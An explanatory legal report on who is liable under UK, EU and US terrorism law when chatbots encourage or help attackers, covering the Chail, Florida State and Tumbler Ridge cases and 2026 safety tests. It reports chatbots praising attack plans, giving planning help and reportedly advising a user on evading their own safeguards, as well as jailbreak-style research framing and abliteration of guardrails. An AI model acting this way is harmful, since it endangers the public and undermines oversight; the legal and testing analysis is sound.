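# Terrorism law and chatbots that encourage attacks: who can be held liable in the UK, the EU and the US

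## Why a chatbot's words are hard to attribute to a person

Under terrorism law in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States, prosecutors can charge people who urge others to attack, spread terrorist material, or train or equip an attacker, as well as those who carry out attacks. Legislators wrote these offences with human speakers and helpers in mind, but a chatbot can produce the same encouragement or instructions without a person composing them. The legal problem is to decide who, if anyone, is liable for the words: the user who typed to the chatbot, the provider who offers it as a service, or the developer who trained or adapted the model behind it.

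Much of the public analysis in Britain comes from the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer who reports to Parliament on how the terrorism statutes work. Jonathan Hall KC held the post from 2019 to November 2026. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) identified radicalisation by chatbot as the hardest problem that generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound) poses for terrorism law.

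### How a reply comes about

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns it learned in training. During training, the developer runs the model through an enormous quantity of writing and adjusts its internal numbers until the predictions improve. The developer usually trains it further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. These refusals and other built-in restrictions are called guardrails. The provider then adds standing instructions, which the user normally does not see, to set the chatbot's name, manner and limits. The trained model computes each reply from these instructions and the user's messages, including earlier ones in the conversation. The choice of words usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

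The output of older software was easier to trace to a person. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, contrasts today's models with systems in which people wrote the rules and the same input gave the same output. When models learn their own patterns, even the engineers who built them often cannot explain why they gave a particular answer. The paper quotes the developer Anthropic: "nobody really knows how they work internally".

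Nobody can predict a chatbot's exact words, but their general character is often quite predictable. Hall points out that the output depends overwhelmingly on what the user asks, and that even a chatbot imitating Osama bin Laden will give a recipe for lemon sponge on request. Still, whoever built that chatbot has a fair idea of what it will produce when a user asks about attacks. Liability therefore depends a good deal on whether an offence requires knowledge of the particular words or only of their general character.

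### The people behind the program

Several people and companies are involved between the first training text and the reply on the user's screen. The table shows what each controls and whether Hall thinks criminal liability for terrorism could extend to them.

| Who | What they control | Hall's view of criminal liability |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The text from which the model learns | Too remote for vast general collections; possible for data tailored to give a model a leaning towards terrorist content |
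| Developer | Training, guardrails, the decision to release | Too remote for a general-purpose model, even one with poor guardrails; possible for a model designed to generate terrorist content |
| Adapter | Further training, add-ons, personas, removal of guardrails | Possible if the aim is to enable terrorist content; otherwise too remote |
| Host | Whether others can find and download the model | Too remote for general-purpose models, where online safety duties may fit better; an open question for specially adapted ones |
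| Provider | Standing instructions, monitoring, closure of accounts | Possible if the chatbot is designed to generate terrorist content |
| User | The messages, and what happens to the replies | Depends on the offence |

Hall leaves out the makers of general-purpose models because he sees them as similar to the makers of any product with both good and bad uses, such as knives. He regards the firms that supply computing power, data centres or payment systems as even more remote.

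One company may have most of these roles, or each may belong to a different firm in a different country. A firm's control over the system also does not always match its closeness to the harm. The Law Commission gives the example of an AI system that diagnoses patients. The healthcare provider can switch the system off but may have had little say in its design, while the firm that prepared the training data never meets a patient but may have shaped the results considerably.

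Hall compares generative AI to a "wicked child" that can do harm but bears no legal responsibility for it. When a child below the age of criminal responsibility does something terrible, anyone looking for a culpable adult has to examine the child's upbringing, education and company. Hall reduces the search to two questions, "what conduct?" and "whose conduct?" A prosecutor has to identify a specific act by a specific person, such as choosing the data, removing a guardrail, writing a persona or typing a prompt, and then find a statute that makes it a crime.

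English courts have long convicted adults of theft for sending small children to steal, because the adult chose the crime and used the child to commit it. A chatbot is only partly comparable to such a child, because its developer has rarely chosen its words the way the adult chose the theft. Most developers are more like a parent who brought a child up badly, and criminal courts seldom punish parents for that.

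### How criminal law connects a person to a harm

Most offences require the defendant to have done something. A failure to act counts only if the defendant had a legal duty to act, and Hall thinks it must be rare for anyone to be a terrorist through omission. This weighs against prosecuting a developer simply for failing to prevent terrorist content.

The prosecution must usually also prove that a person had a particular state of mind. Depending on the offence, this is intention, knowledge, belief or recklessness (being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it). In an example from the Law Commission, a company lets an AI system write to investors without supervision, and the system sends them false statements because these win more business. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is a crime, but no employee knew of any particular statement. To prove recklessness, the prosecution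 would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. The same difficulty arises if the machine-written messages encourage terrorism.

One rule about intention, however, could make liability easier to establish. English courts can find that a defendant intended a result that he foresaw as virtually certain, even if he did not want it. Hall observes that the creator of a model with hundreds of thousands or millions of users may be virtually certain that one of them will get it to produce terrorist content. He treats this as a reason to draft any new offence narrowly, since the same could be true of the developer of a word processor.

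Some offences, such as murder, also require that the defendant caused a result. The Law Commission gives the usual tests: the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, it was reasonably foreseeable, and no intervening act or event broke the chain of causation. In criminal cases, the free and deliberate act of another adult ordinarily breaks that chain. A man who reads a chatbot's praise and decides to stab someone has acted freely in this sense, so the provider has not, in law, caused the stabbing. Hall draws a parallel with Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper at Finsbury Park Mosque in 2017 and was obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs. The BBC was not liable, and it had no duty to consider that a viewer might react as Osborne did.

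A court can convict both the person who commits an offence, called the principal, and an accessory who helped or encouraged them to commit it. But the offence must have taken place, and the accessory must have known what they were assisting. Hall accepts that prosecutors could charge a developer who deliberately helped a user to commit a terrorist offence, but he thinks the link between the two would be impossible to prove in most cases.

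Liability is also harder to establish when a machine wrote the words. If a human preacher incites an attack, he may be the principal in an offence of encouragement, and those who knowingly helped him spread the message may be accessories to it. A chatbot commits no offence, so in a closed conversation, which no human but the user sees, there may be no crime of encouragement for the developer to have assisted, only the attack itself.

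Other offences do not require a completed crime. Two people who agree to bomb a station are guilty of conspiracy even if they never carry out the plan. But a conspiracy needs at least two humans, so nobody can conspire with a chatbot. The UK offences of encouraging or assisting crime also apply whether or not the crime follows. Tool offences apply at an even earlier stage. They cover making or supplying an article for criminal use, such as hacking software, and the prosecutor does not have to identify the criminal who would use it. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/541* (2017), which sets minimum rules on terrorism offences for most member states, publicly provoking terrorism and training terrorists are also punishable even if no attack takes place. These offences suit machine-written content better than accessory liability does, because the prosecutor does not have to link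 the developer to a particular attack. The prosecutor must still prove the mental element, which is often harder.

### Why a company can stand trial and its software cannot

Software, unlike a company, has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The Law Commission is concerned about "liability gaps", harms for which no person or company is liable. It adds that plenty of harm done by humans also leads to no liability, and that not every gap needs filling. It raises the option of granting some AI systems legal personality but does not recommend it. One objection is that developers could then use the system to shield themselves from liability.

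A company can commit an offence with a mental element only if someone's state of mind counts as the company's. The traditional English test considered only individuals who represented the company's "directing mind and will". Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes from December 2023 and for all crimes in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* recounts. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that, since 29 June 2026, section 250 has made a company guilty of any UK offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The rule extends to certain foreign companies. Hargreaves (2026) warns in *Section 250* that a good compliance programme is no defence. The change matters for large AI companies, where the people who make decisions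 about a model may be well below board level. But section 250 applies only if a senior manager committed the offence, with the knowledge or intention it requires.

The European Union requires member states to make a company liable when a person in a leading position commits a terrorist offence for its benefit, or when that person's poor supervision allows a subordinate to do so. In the United States, the terrorism chapter of the federal criminal code, in govinfo's *Title 18*, defines a "person" as any individual or entity that can hold an interest in property, a definition that covers companies but not computer programs.

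Civil claims, in which victims sue for compensation, have a lower standard of proof and often require no guilty mind. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reported that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that English private law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime. The Taskforce's statement covers only private law and harm that nobody inflicted deliberately, so it offers little guidance on terrorism prosecutions.

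### What counts as terrorism

Under section 1 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, terrorism is the use or threat of certain actions, including serious violence, serious damage to property, endangering life and seriously disrupting an electronic system. The use or threat must be designed to influence a government or an international governmental organisation, or to intimidate the public or a section of it. Its purpose must be to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. If the attacker uses firearms or explosives, the prosecution need not prove that the act was designed to influence or intimidate, as the campaign group Liberty notes, but it must still prove that the purpose was to advance such a cause.

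Because of that last requirement, the prosecution did not treat the 2024 killings in Southport as terrorism. It had no evidence that the killer, Axel Rudakubana, wanted to advance any such cause. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2025) saw no reason to doubt that conclusion under current law. A cause need not be a concrete goal. Earlier British statutes referred to political "ends", and *The Meaning of Cause* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2025) suggests that the wording may have changed because religious and ideological motives are harder to express as objectives.

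EU law does not separately require that the offender be advancing a cause. The directive lists serious crimes, such as attacks on life, kidnapping and hostage-taking, and treats them as terrorist offences when the offender aims to seriously intimidate a population, unduly compel a government or international organisation to do or not do something, or seriously destabilise the fundamental structures of a country or international organisation. Ireland and Denmark took no part in adopting the directive and were not bound by it.

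The US definition of terrorism depends on the apparent purpose of the conduct. Domestic terrorism consists of criminal acts dangerous to human life, mainly within US territory, that "appear to be intended" to intimidate or coerce civilians, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect a government's conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. International terrorism involves similar aims but takes place mainly abroad or crosses borders. The Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Terrorism* (2021) explains that no federal provision expressly prohibits domestic terrorism, and prosecutors choose among other federal offences that fit the violence.

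All of these definitions depend on what a human attacker wants or appears to want, so the same chatbot reply can concern terrorism in one conversation and ordinary murder in another. If a man plans to kill his landlord over a debt and the chatbot's replies praise the plan, the terrorism statutes do not apply, however violent the language.

### A running example

A man opposes a government policy and wants to force ministers to drop it. Over several weeks, he tells a chatbot in private that he will attack a politician who supports the policy. The replies praise the plan, and he carries out the attack. This hypothetical case resembles that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle after a chatbot had responded approvingly to his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

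The attack is terrorism under the UK definition because it involves serious violence and was meant to influence the government and advance a political cause. It also meets the EU definition if the prosecution proves that he meant to unduly compel the government, and the US definition because he appears to have intended to influence policy by intimidation or coercion. The man is responsible for the attack whatever the chatbot's replies contained. Who else might be liable depends on where the chatbot came from.

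In variant 1, the chatbot is a large company's general-purpose product. The company is both its developer and its provider, and sells it to millions of people for lawful uses. The company's staff have never heard of the man unless its monitoring has flagged his account.

In variant 2, the chatbot is a persona imitating a terrorist leader. Another user created it on a character platform, a service where people design characters for others to talk to. That user wrote the persona's name, history and way of speaking, perhaps as propaganda or as a tasteless joke. The platform is the provider, and the underlying model may come from another company that knows nothing about the persona.

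In variant 3, a supporter of a banned terrorist group has trained an existing model further on the group's propaganda and released it for anyone to download. The man may be running it on his own computer, in which case no provider could have read the conversation or cut it off. The supporter wants attacks to happen but does not know that the man exists.

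## What chatbots have said to attackers, and what tests show

A chatbot's replies can encourage a person who is already thinking about violence, or give that person practical help. The provider may notice the danger and fail to warn the police. Different offences and duties apply to each of these. Most of what the public knows about attackers' conversations with chatbots comes from lawsuits that no court has decided. The main exception is the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, in which a judge made findings of fact after hearing six days of psychiatric evidence, some of it about a chatbot.

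### Chail and the companion called Sarai

Shortly after 8 a.m. on Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes the months leading up to this.

On 2 December, Chail had joined Replika, an app on which users create artificial companions, and created one called Sarai. Three days later, he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he wrote on 11 December that he would probably die achieving his purpose, the chatbot replied that his purpose was to live. On 17 December, he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The sentencing remarks do not give the reply, but journalists at an earlier hearing reported it as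 "that's very wise". On 22 December, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that he could. On Christmas Eve, he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but also that the two of them would be united in death.

Almost all of this was encouragement rather than practical help. Chail recorded one piece of information from the chatbot in his journal, that the Queen would be at a castle. He found his equipment and researched Windsor through ordinary shopping and web searches. The plan was also much older than the conversations. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it in early 2021, when he applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow in November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

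Two of the three psychiatrists discussed the chatbot's effect on Chail. Dr Brown, who was treating him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement he seemed to have received. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed with Brown about whether Chail was psychotic, but he also thought that the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Chail told Brown that the figures he called angels, including Sarai, had encouraged him but had never told him to kill the Queen, and that the prospect of joining Sarai after death was quite a big motive.

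The judge, Hilliard, found that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas Day and that his belief that he was talking to an angel through the chatbot was a delusion. But the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness, and the judge held that Chail's responsibility was still significant. He did not find that the chatbot had caused the attempt, and did not need to decide the point because only Chail was before the court. The chatbot's replies were part of the build-up to the attempt, but he accepted that Chail abandoned the plan because he remembered the reply about his purpose being to live.

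Chail pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign, an offence under the Treason Act 1842, and to having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. He received nine years' custody, beginning in hospital, with a further five years on licence.

None of these is a terrorism offence. Chail wrote in his journal that he was an assassin and not a terrorist, but that would not have bound a court. He wanted to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919 and, more widely, to destroy old empires, an ideology he drew partly from *Star Wars*. A court could well have found that this was a political, racial or ideological cause. But a crossbow is probably not a firearm under the Terrorism Act 2000, so the prosecution would also have had to prove that he meant to influence the government or intimidate the public. A man who wants revenge may intend neither, unlike the attacker in the running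 example, who wants ministers to drop a policy. The US definition might fit Chail's conduct a little better, because it includes acts that appear intended to affect a government's conduct by assassination.

### Florida State University

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August 2026. She claims that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and also sued it, alleging that it aided violent acts. WHNZ's *AI Report* (2026) adds that Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, has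 cited the case as evidence that chatbots make mass shootings worse.

These are allegations that ChatGPT gave practical help. OpenAI denies responsibility, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. If a court accepts that ChatGPT gave the gunman useful information, it will still have to ask whether he could have found it elsewhere and whether he had already decided to attack when he asked.

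The Florida State shooting also may not be terrorism legally. Because the killer used a gun, a British prosecutor would have to prove only that he was advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Neither the lawsuits nor the murder charges depend on proving such a cause. EU law does not require one either, so an aim of seriously intimidating a population would be enough. The US definition could apply if the shooting appeared intended to intimidate or coerce civilians.

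### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people at her home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She injured dozens more and then killed herself. In June 2025, OpenAI had banned an account linked to her because of concerns about violence. The company did not tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack, according to AFP's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). OpenAI staff had also flagged her use of ChatGPT internally, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps* page, which summarises research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online harm.

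OpenAI acknowledges the ban and its decision not to call the police. The content of the conversations and their effect on her are in dispute. Victims, their families and the province of British Columbia are suing the company in the United States. In early December 2026, a California judge ordered that the conversations be made public (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Days later, McQue reported on new court filings that quote them. According to the filings, OpenAI failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings (*How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*, 2026). *Mother Jones* had already reported in September that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its own safeguards (cited in Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

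OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story. The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and disputes their claim that updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for her to obtain violent content. If she was using ChatGPT that autumn, the June ban had not kept her off it.

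The 1,800 refusals are good evidence that the guardrails often worked, but they do not show what ChatGPT gave her on other occasions, and one complete answer could matter more than hundreds of refusals. They also do not show that anyone at OpenAI was warned 1,800 times, because software can refuse a request without any employee hearing of it. The internal flag is different, because people at OpenAI looked at the account and made a decision about it.

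The failure to warn raises a separate factual question that requires evidence beyond the chat logs. That evidence would have to show what information OpenAI's staff had in June 2025, what the Canadian police would have done with a report, and whether that would have prevented a shooting eight months later. OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn.

As with Florida State, accounts of the Tumbler Ridge litigation do not centre on a political or ideological cause. Without one, the attack would fall outside the UK definition of terrorism for the same reason as the Southport killings. It is still the fullest public example of a provider that saw warning signs before an attack, and the same questions about warning would arise if the killer had been a terrorist.

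### The wider set of cases

Some other plots are closer to terrorism in the ordinary sense. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, reviewed them in October 2026. Its paper *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, and analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters used chatbots. It focuses on operational use and leaves aside the much more common use of AI to make propaganda. In a recent case, police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege both an extremist ideology and the use of AI in the potential planning. If they can prove the ideology, the case would have the element that is hard to find in the two shootings.

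Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives a larger count of more than 30 public cases, recorded by July 2026, in which attackers or plotters used AI as an "operational assistant". The organisation, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, links these cases to more than 70 deaths. The total includes violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism, so it is not a count of terrorist offences. The deaths might also have happened without a chatbot.

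The evidence of use by an established terrorist group comes mainly from Nigeria. ICCT describes a Cambridge University project in which researchers interviewed militants from the jihadist group Boko Haram. The militants said they used chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics, and got around the guardrails easily. Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Few lawyers would doubt that Boko Haram's attacks are terrorism. But the militants were already fighting for the group, so the interviews are evidence of practical help and provide little evidence on whether a chatbot can persuade anyone to become a terrorist.

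### How chatbots respond in tests

In a January 2024 newspaper article, Hall described an early, informal test of persuasion in which he signed up to the character platform Character.AI and chatted with several personas that imitated extremists. One of them, presented in its profile as a senior leader of Islamic State, professed devotion to the group and tried to recruit him. In a later analysis, GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, asked whether his evidence was strong enough for a warning that had attracted so much attention and might shape policy. The caution is fair, because Hall went looking for extremist personas. His test showed that other users could find them too and that no human had to write the recruiting messages, but it did not show that such messages win recruits.

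Three larger tests followed in 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published the first in March, with CNN. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Tech Against Terrorism published the other two, in July and October. The October result depends a good deal on the pass mark, which CBS News gives in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

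| Test | What the researchers tested | How they tested it | What they counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, March 2026 | 10 popular chatbots | Posed as 13-year-old boys in the US and Ireland, in 18 scenarios, in late 2025 | Help for a would-be attacker | Help about three-quarters of the time, on average |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | 27 leading models | Nearly 2,500 single questions, with no follow-up | Help beyond what a web search easily finds | About a third of responses |
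| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | More than 130 models, some without guardrails | Hundreds of requests that an attacker might make | One complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or a score below 90 out of 100 | Three in five models failed |

The percentages are not comparable. CCDH and the July test counted responses, while the October test counted models, and a model could fail it with a single answer. The July test also used a stricter standard for help than CCDH, excluding information that a web search would easily turn up. The table therefore does not show that chatbots became safer between March and July and then more dangerous by October.

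The averages also hide large differences between products. In the CCDH study, ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, and the ten chatbots discouraged violence in only 12% of cases on average. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. That result would make it hard for a company to argue that no chatbot could do better.

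CCDH mostly measured practical help, and it found encouragement less often. IBTimes UK reports that in a study of more than 700 responses, Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, which included unprompted suggestions of action against public figures. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, wished one would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!", a reply that would be hard to defend as neutral information.

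In the July test, the models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the researchers presented the same technical request as research. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as a minimum, because it asked single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. A real user can rephrase a request or return to it later.

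A user's claim to be a researcher matters for liability as well as for safety. It lets the provider say that the request looked innocent, which the provider cannot do if the user stated a violent purpose and the model helped anyway. Many people who say they are researchers are telling the truth.

### Models without guardrails

Both Tech Against Terrorism tests included models from which someone had removed the ability to refuse, a process called abliteration. This requires access to a model's internal numbers, which some developers publish for anyone to download and alter. In July, two such models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, and in October all the abliterated models tested failed. Because the October sample included these models, its overall failure rate is not the rate for the chatbots most people use.

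The clearest comparison is between two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The original scored 97 out of 100, and the version altered by abliteration scored about three. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the original rejected dangerous requests, while the altered version gave specific details on carrying out attacks, financing terrorism and promoting radical ideologies. A test of the original would have suggested that its developer had acted responsibly. Almost all of the difference came from the person who altered the model, so Hall's distinction between developers of general-purpose models and those who adapt them matters in practice.

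Altered models are easy to find. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that advertised uncensored or unprotected models. Anadolu Agency's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) includes replies from Hugging Face and Meta. Hugging Face said that it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, but that some of the report's recommendations could harm open research. Meta pointed to its safety evaluations and its ban on harmful or illegal uses.

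The October report found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is compatible with the interviews from Nigeria, since Boko Haram's members may be using other models. So there is little public evidence so far of variant 3 of the running example, in which a supporter of a banned group trains and releases his own model, although doing so is technically easy.

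### Whether chatbots cause attacks

To show that a chatbot caused an attack, someone would have to show that the attack would not have happened without it, or at least not at that time or in that way. Tests cannot show this because they measure only what a model will supply. The researchers who typed the requests did not intend to hurt anyone, so the results don't show what a reader would do with the answers.

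Chat logs come closer to showing how chatbots affect attackers, but investigators usually read them because an attack has already taken place. Many other people may have received similar replies and done nothing, and some may have given up a plan after a refusal or a suggestion to seek help. Without knowing about these people, nobody can say how much a given reply raises the risk of violence. ICCT cites research arguing that features of chatbots tend to reinforce radicalisation. Chail's conversations make this plausible, but his case also shows how hard it is to apply such a finding to one man, because he had the plan and the weapon before he started using the chatbot.

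Practical help is easier to trace than encouragement, because the chat log and the crime scene can confirm that an attacker asked for a detail, received it and used it. The defence will argue that the detail was available elsewhere. The July test was an attempt to address that argument, and its result suggests that about a third of the models' responses added something to what a search would easily have provided. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning gradually. On that view, chatbots may make attacks somewhat more likely overall, even though no court can be sure that a chatbot made the difference in any particular attack.

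## UK offences of encouraging terrorism and spreading terrorist publications

Sections 1 and 2 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* make it an offence to encourage terrorism or spread terrorist publications, whether or not the words persuade anyone. Prosecutors therefore need not show that a chatbot caused an attack. They must prove that the defendant put the words before other people and either intended them to encourage or assist terrorism or was reckless about whether they would. Both elements are hard to prove when software wrote the words and only one person read them.

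### Encouragement of terrorism

Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as encouraging members of the public to commit, prepare or instigate acts of terrorism. It also covers encouraging certain crimes under international treaties, such as hijacking. According to the Act's explanatory notes, Parliament created the offence to meet a Council of Europe requirement to punish "public provocation to commit a terrorist offence".

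A statement is a communication of any description, including pictures or sounds without words. The definition does not require a human to have composed it, so a chatbot's reply can probably be a statement. The offence is about publishing, and people often publish words they did not write, which counts against a possible defence argument that a communication needs a communicator.

The encouragement can be direct or indirect, and need not concern a particular attack. Indirect encouragement includes glorification, which the Act defines as including "any form of praise or celebration". Praise automatically counts as indirect encouragement only if members of the public could reasonably infer that they should emulate the conduct in present circumstances. In *Explanation of offence* (2026), Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, gives the example of circulating a picture of Brenton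 Tarrant, who murdered Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, and calling him a "hero". Merely arousing sympathy for terrorists' aims is not enough. Hall therefore thinks branded propaganda and pictures of atrocities will often fall outside the offence, whether or not AI produced them.

Until April 2019, the test was how the people who received the statement were likely to understand it. Parliament changed the test to how a reasonable person would be likely to understand it. The court must consider the whole statement and the circumstances of its publication, which matters for chatbots because their replies can be short and depend on what the user has just typed. The reply reported in Chail's case, "that's very wise", is harmless by itself but encouraging as an answer to a message about assassination. Chail's delusion that he was talking to an angel should not affect how a reasonable person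 would understand the reply.

At the time of publication, the defendant must intend members of the public to be encouraged, or be reckless as to whether they will be. But the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation points out that someone who hopes to encourage terrorism commits no offence under section 1 if the statement itself does not meet the test. A developer who wants his chatbot to radicalise people is therefore not guilty of encouragement if it produces only bland replies.

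The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. The offence covers acts abroad by people of any nationality and by foreign companies, which matters because many chatbot providers are based in the United States. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too. In England and Wales, a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who needs the Attorney General's permission if the offence took place abroad or concerned another country's affairs.

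### Terrorist publications

A person can commit the section 2 offence without the words reaching the public, by giving, selling or lending a terrorist publication to one other person, transmitting its contents electronically, or providing a service that enables others to read it. Possessing such a publication with a view to doing any of these things is also an offence.

Under the *Terrorism Act 2006*, a publication is any article or record that contains something to read, hear or watch. Records include temporary electronic ones that exist only while their contents are being transmitted. On that definition, the text of a chatbot's reply can be a publication while it travels to the user's screen, even if nobody saves it.

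A publication counts as a terrorist publication if it encourages terrorism, under a test close to the one in section 1. It also counts if it is likely to help someone commit or prepare an attack and at least some recipients would understand that to be its whole or main purpose. Detailed instructions from a chatbot might qualify if the user had announced a terrorist plan and the chatbot presented them as help with it, but a general explanation of how fertiliser burns usually would not.

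The mental element of the section 2 offence differs slightly from that of section 1. Under section 1, the defendant must intend or be reckless about the effect of "the statement". Under section 2, he must intend "an effect of his conduct" to be encouragement or assistance, or be reckless about whether it has that effect. The difference could matter a good deal for someone who sets up a chatbot knowing what kind of material it will produce but not the exact words, though it rarely matters when someone shares a video he has watched. The maximum sentence is also 15 years.

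Prosecutors regularly use section 2 against people who share material online. In September 2026, a court sentenced a 24-year-old man from Kent to eight years in prison for sharing Islamic State beheading videos, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026). A jury had convicted him of disseminating terrorist publications and expressing support for a banned organisation. The same charges could have applied if software had generated the videos, because he would still have shared them.

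### Support for banned groups

The Terrorism Act 2000 contains further offences concerning proscribed organisations, which are groups the government has banned as terrorist. Section 12(1) makes it an offence to invite support for one. In the leading case, the preacher Anjem Choudary was prosecuted over lectures and an oath of allegiance to Islamic State. The Court of Appeal held in 2016 that support can include approval or endorsement as well as practical help, but that the defendant must know he is inviting it. Simply holding or expressing a supportive opinion was not enough.

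In 2019 Parliament extended the law by adding section 12(1A), which makes it an offence to express an opinion or belief that supports a banned organisation while being reckless as to whether a person to whom it is directed will be encouraged to support the organisation. The offence can be committed even if the opinion or belief is expressed to only one person.

Section 13 covers displaying clothing or articles, such as flags, in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion that the person belongs to or supports a banned group. It also covers publishing images of them. In *Pwr v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022), which concerned flags of the Kurdish group PKK at a London demonstration, the Supreme Court held that the prosecution need not prove that the defendant knew the flag's significance or meant to show support. Jenny Jones' *Crime and Policing Bill Committee Stage Day 13* (2026) records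 an objection in the House of Lords that this kind of offence can be unfair because it punishes people without regard to intent, even if the law is clear enough for them to foresee what it forbids.

| Offence | What the defendant does | Who must receive it | Mental element | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1, 2006 Act | Publishes a statement encouraging terrorism | The public or a section of it | Intention or recklessness about encouraging terrorism | 15 years |
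| Section 2, 2006 Act | Circulates, transmits or gives access to a terrorist publication | One person is enough | Intention or recklessness about encouraging or assisting terrorism | 15 years |
| Section 12(1), 2000 Act | Invites support for a banned group | One person is enough | Knowledge that the words invite support | 14 years |
| Section 12(1A), 2000 Act | Expresses an opinion or belief supporting a banned group | One person is enough | Recklessness about encouraging support | 14 years |
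| Section 13, 2000 Act | Displays an article, or publishes its image, so as to arouse suspicion of support | People in a public place, or viewers of the image | No intention to show support needed | 6 months |

The offences in sections 12 and 13 largely do not cover foreign companies. For acts abroad, they apply only to UK nationals and residents, and the *Terrorism Act 2006* defines both as individuals.

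### The user in a closed conversation

A user who asks a chatbot for propaganda and then posts it is in the same legal position as someone who wrote it on a word processor. Hall sees no gap in the law here because the user knows what the text contains before publishing it. A user can also become the publisher of words that the chatbot produced without being asked by adopting them, for example by copying a reply into a group chat.

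Hall's 2023 report separately considers users who publish nothing. In his scenario A, the "closed loop", a person has a radicalising conversation with a chatbot and nobody else sees it. Hall concludes that the user commits no publication offence, however inflammatory his messages, because they reach only a machine. Urging a chatbot to commit terrorism or support Islamic State is not a terrorism offence either, because in law a chatbot can do neither.

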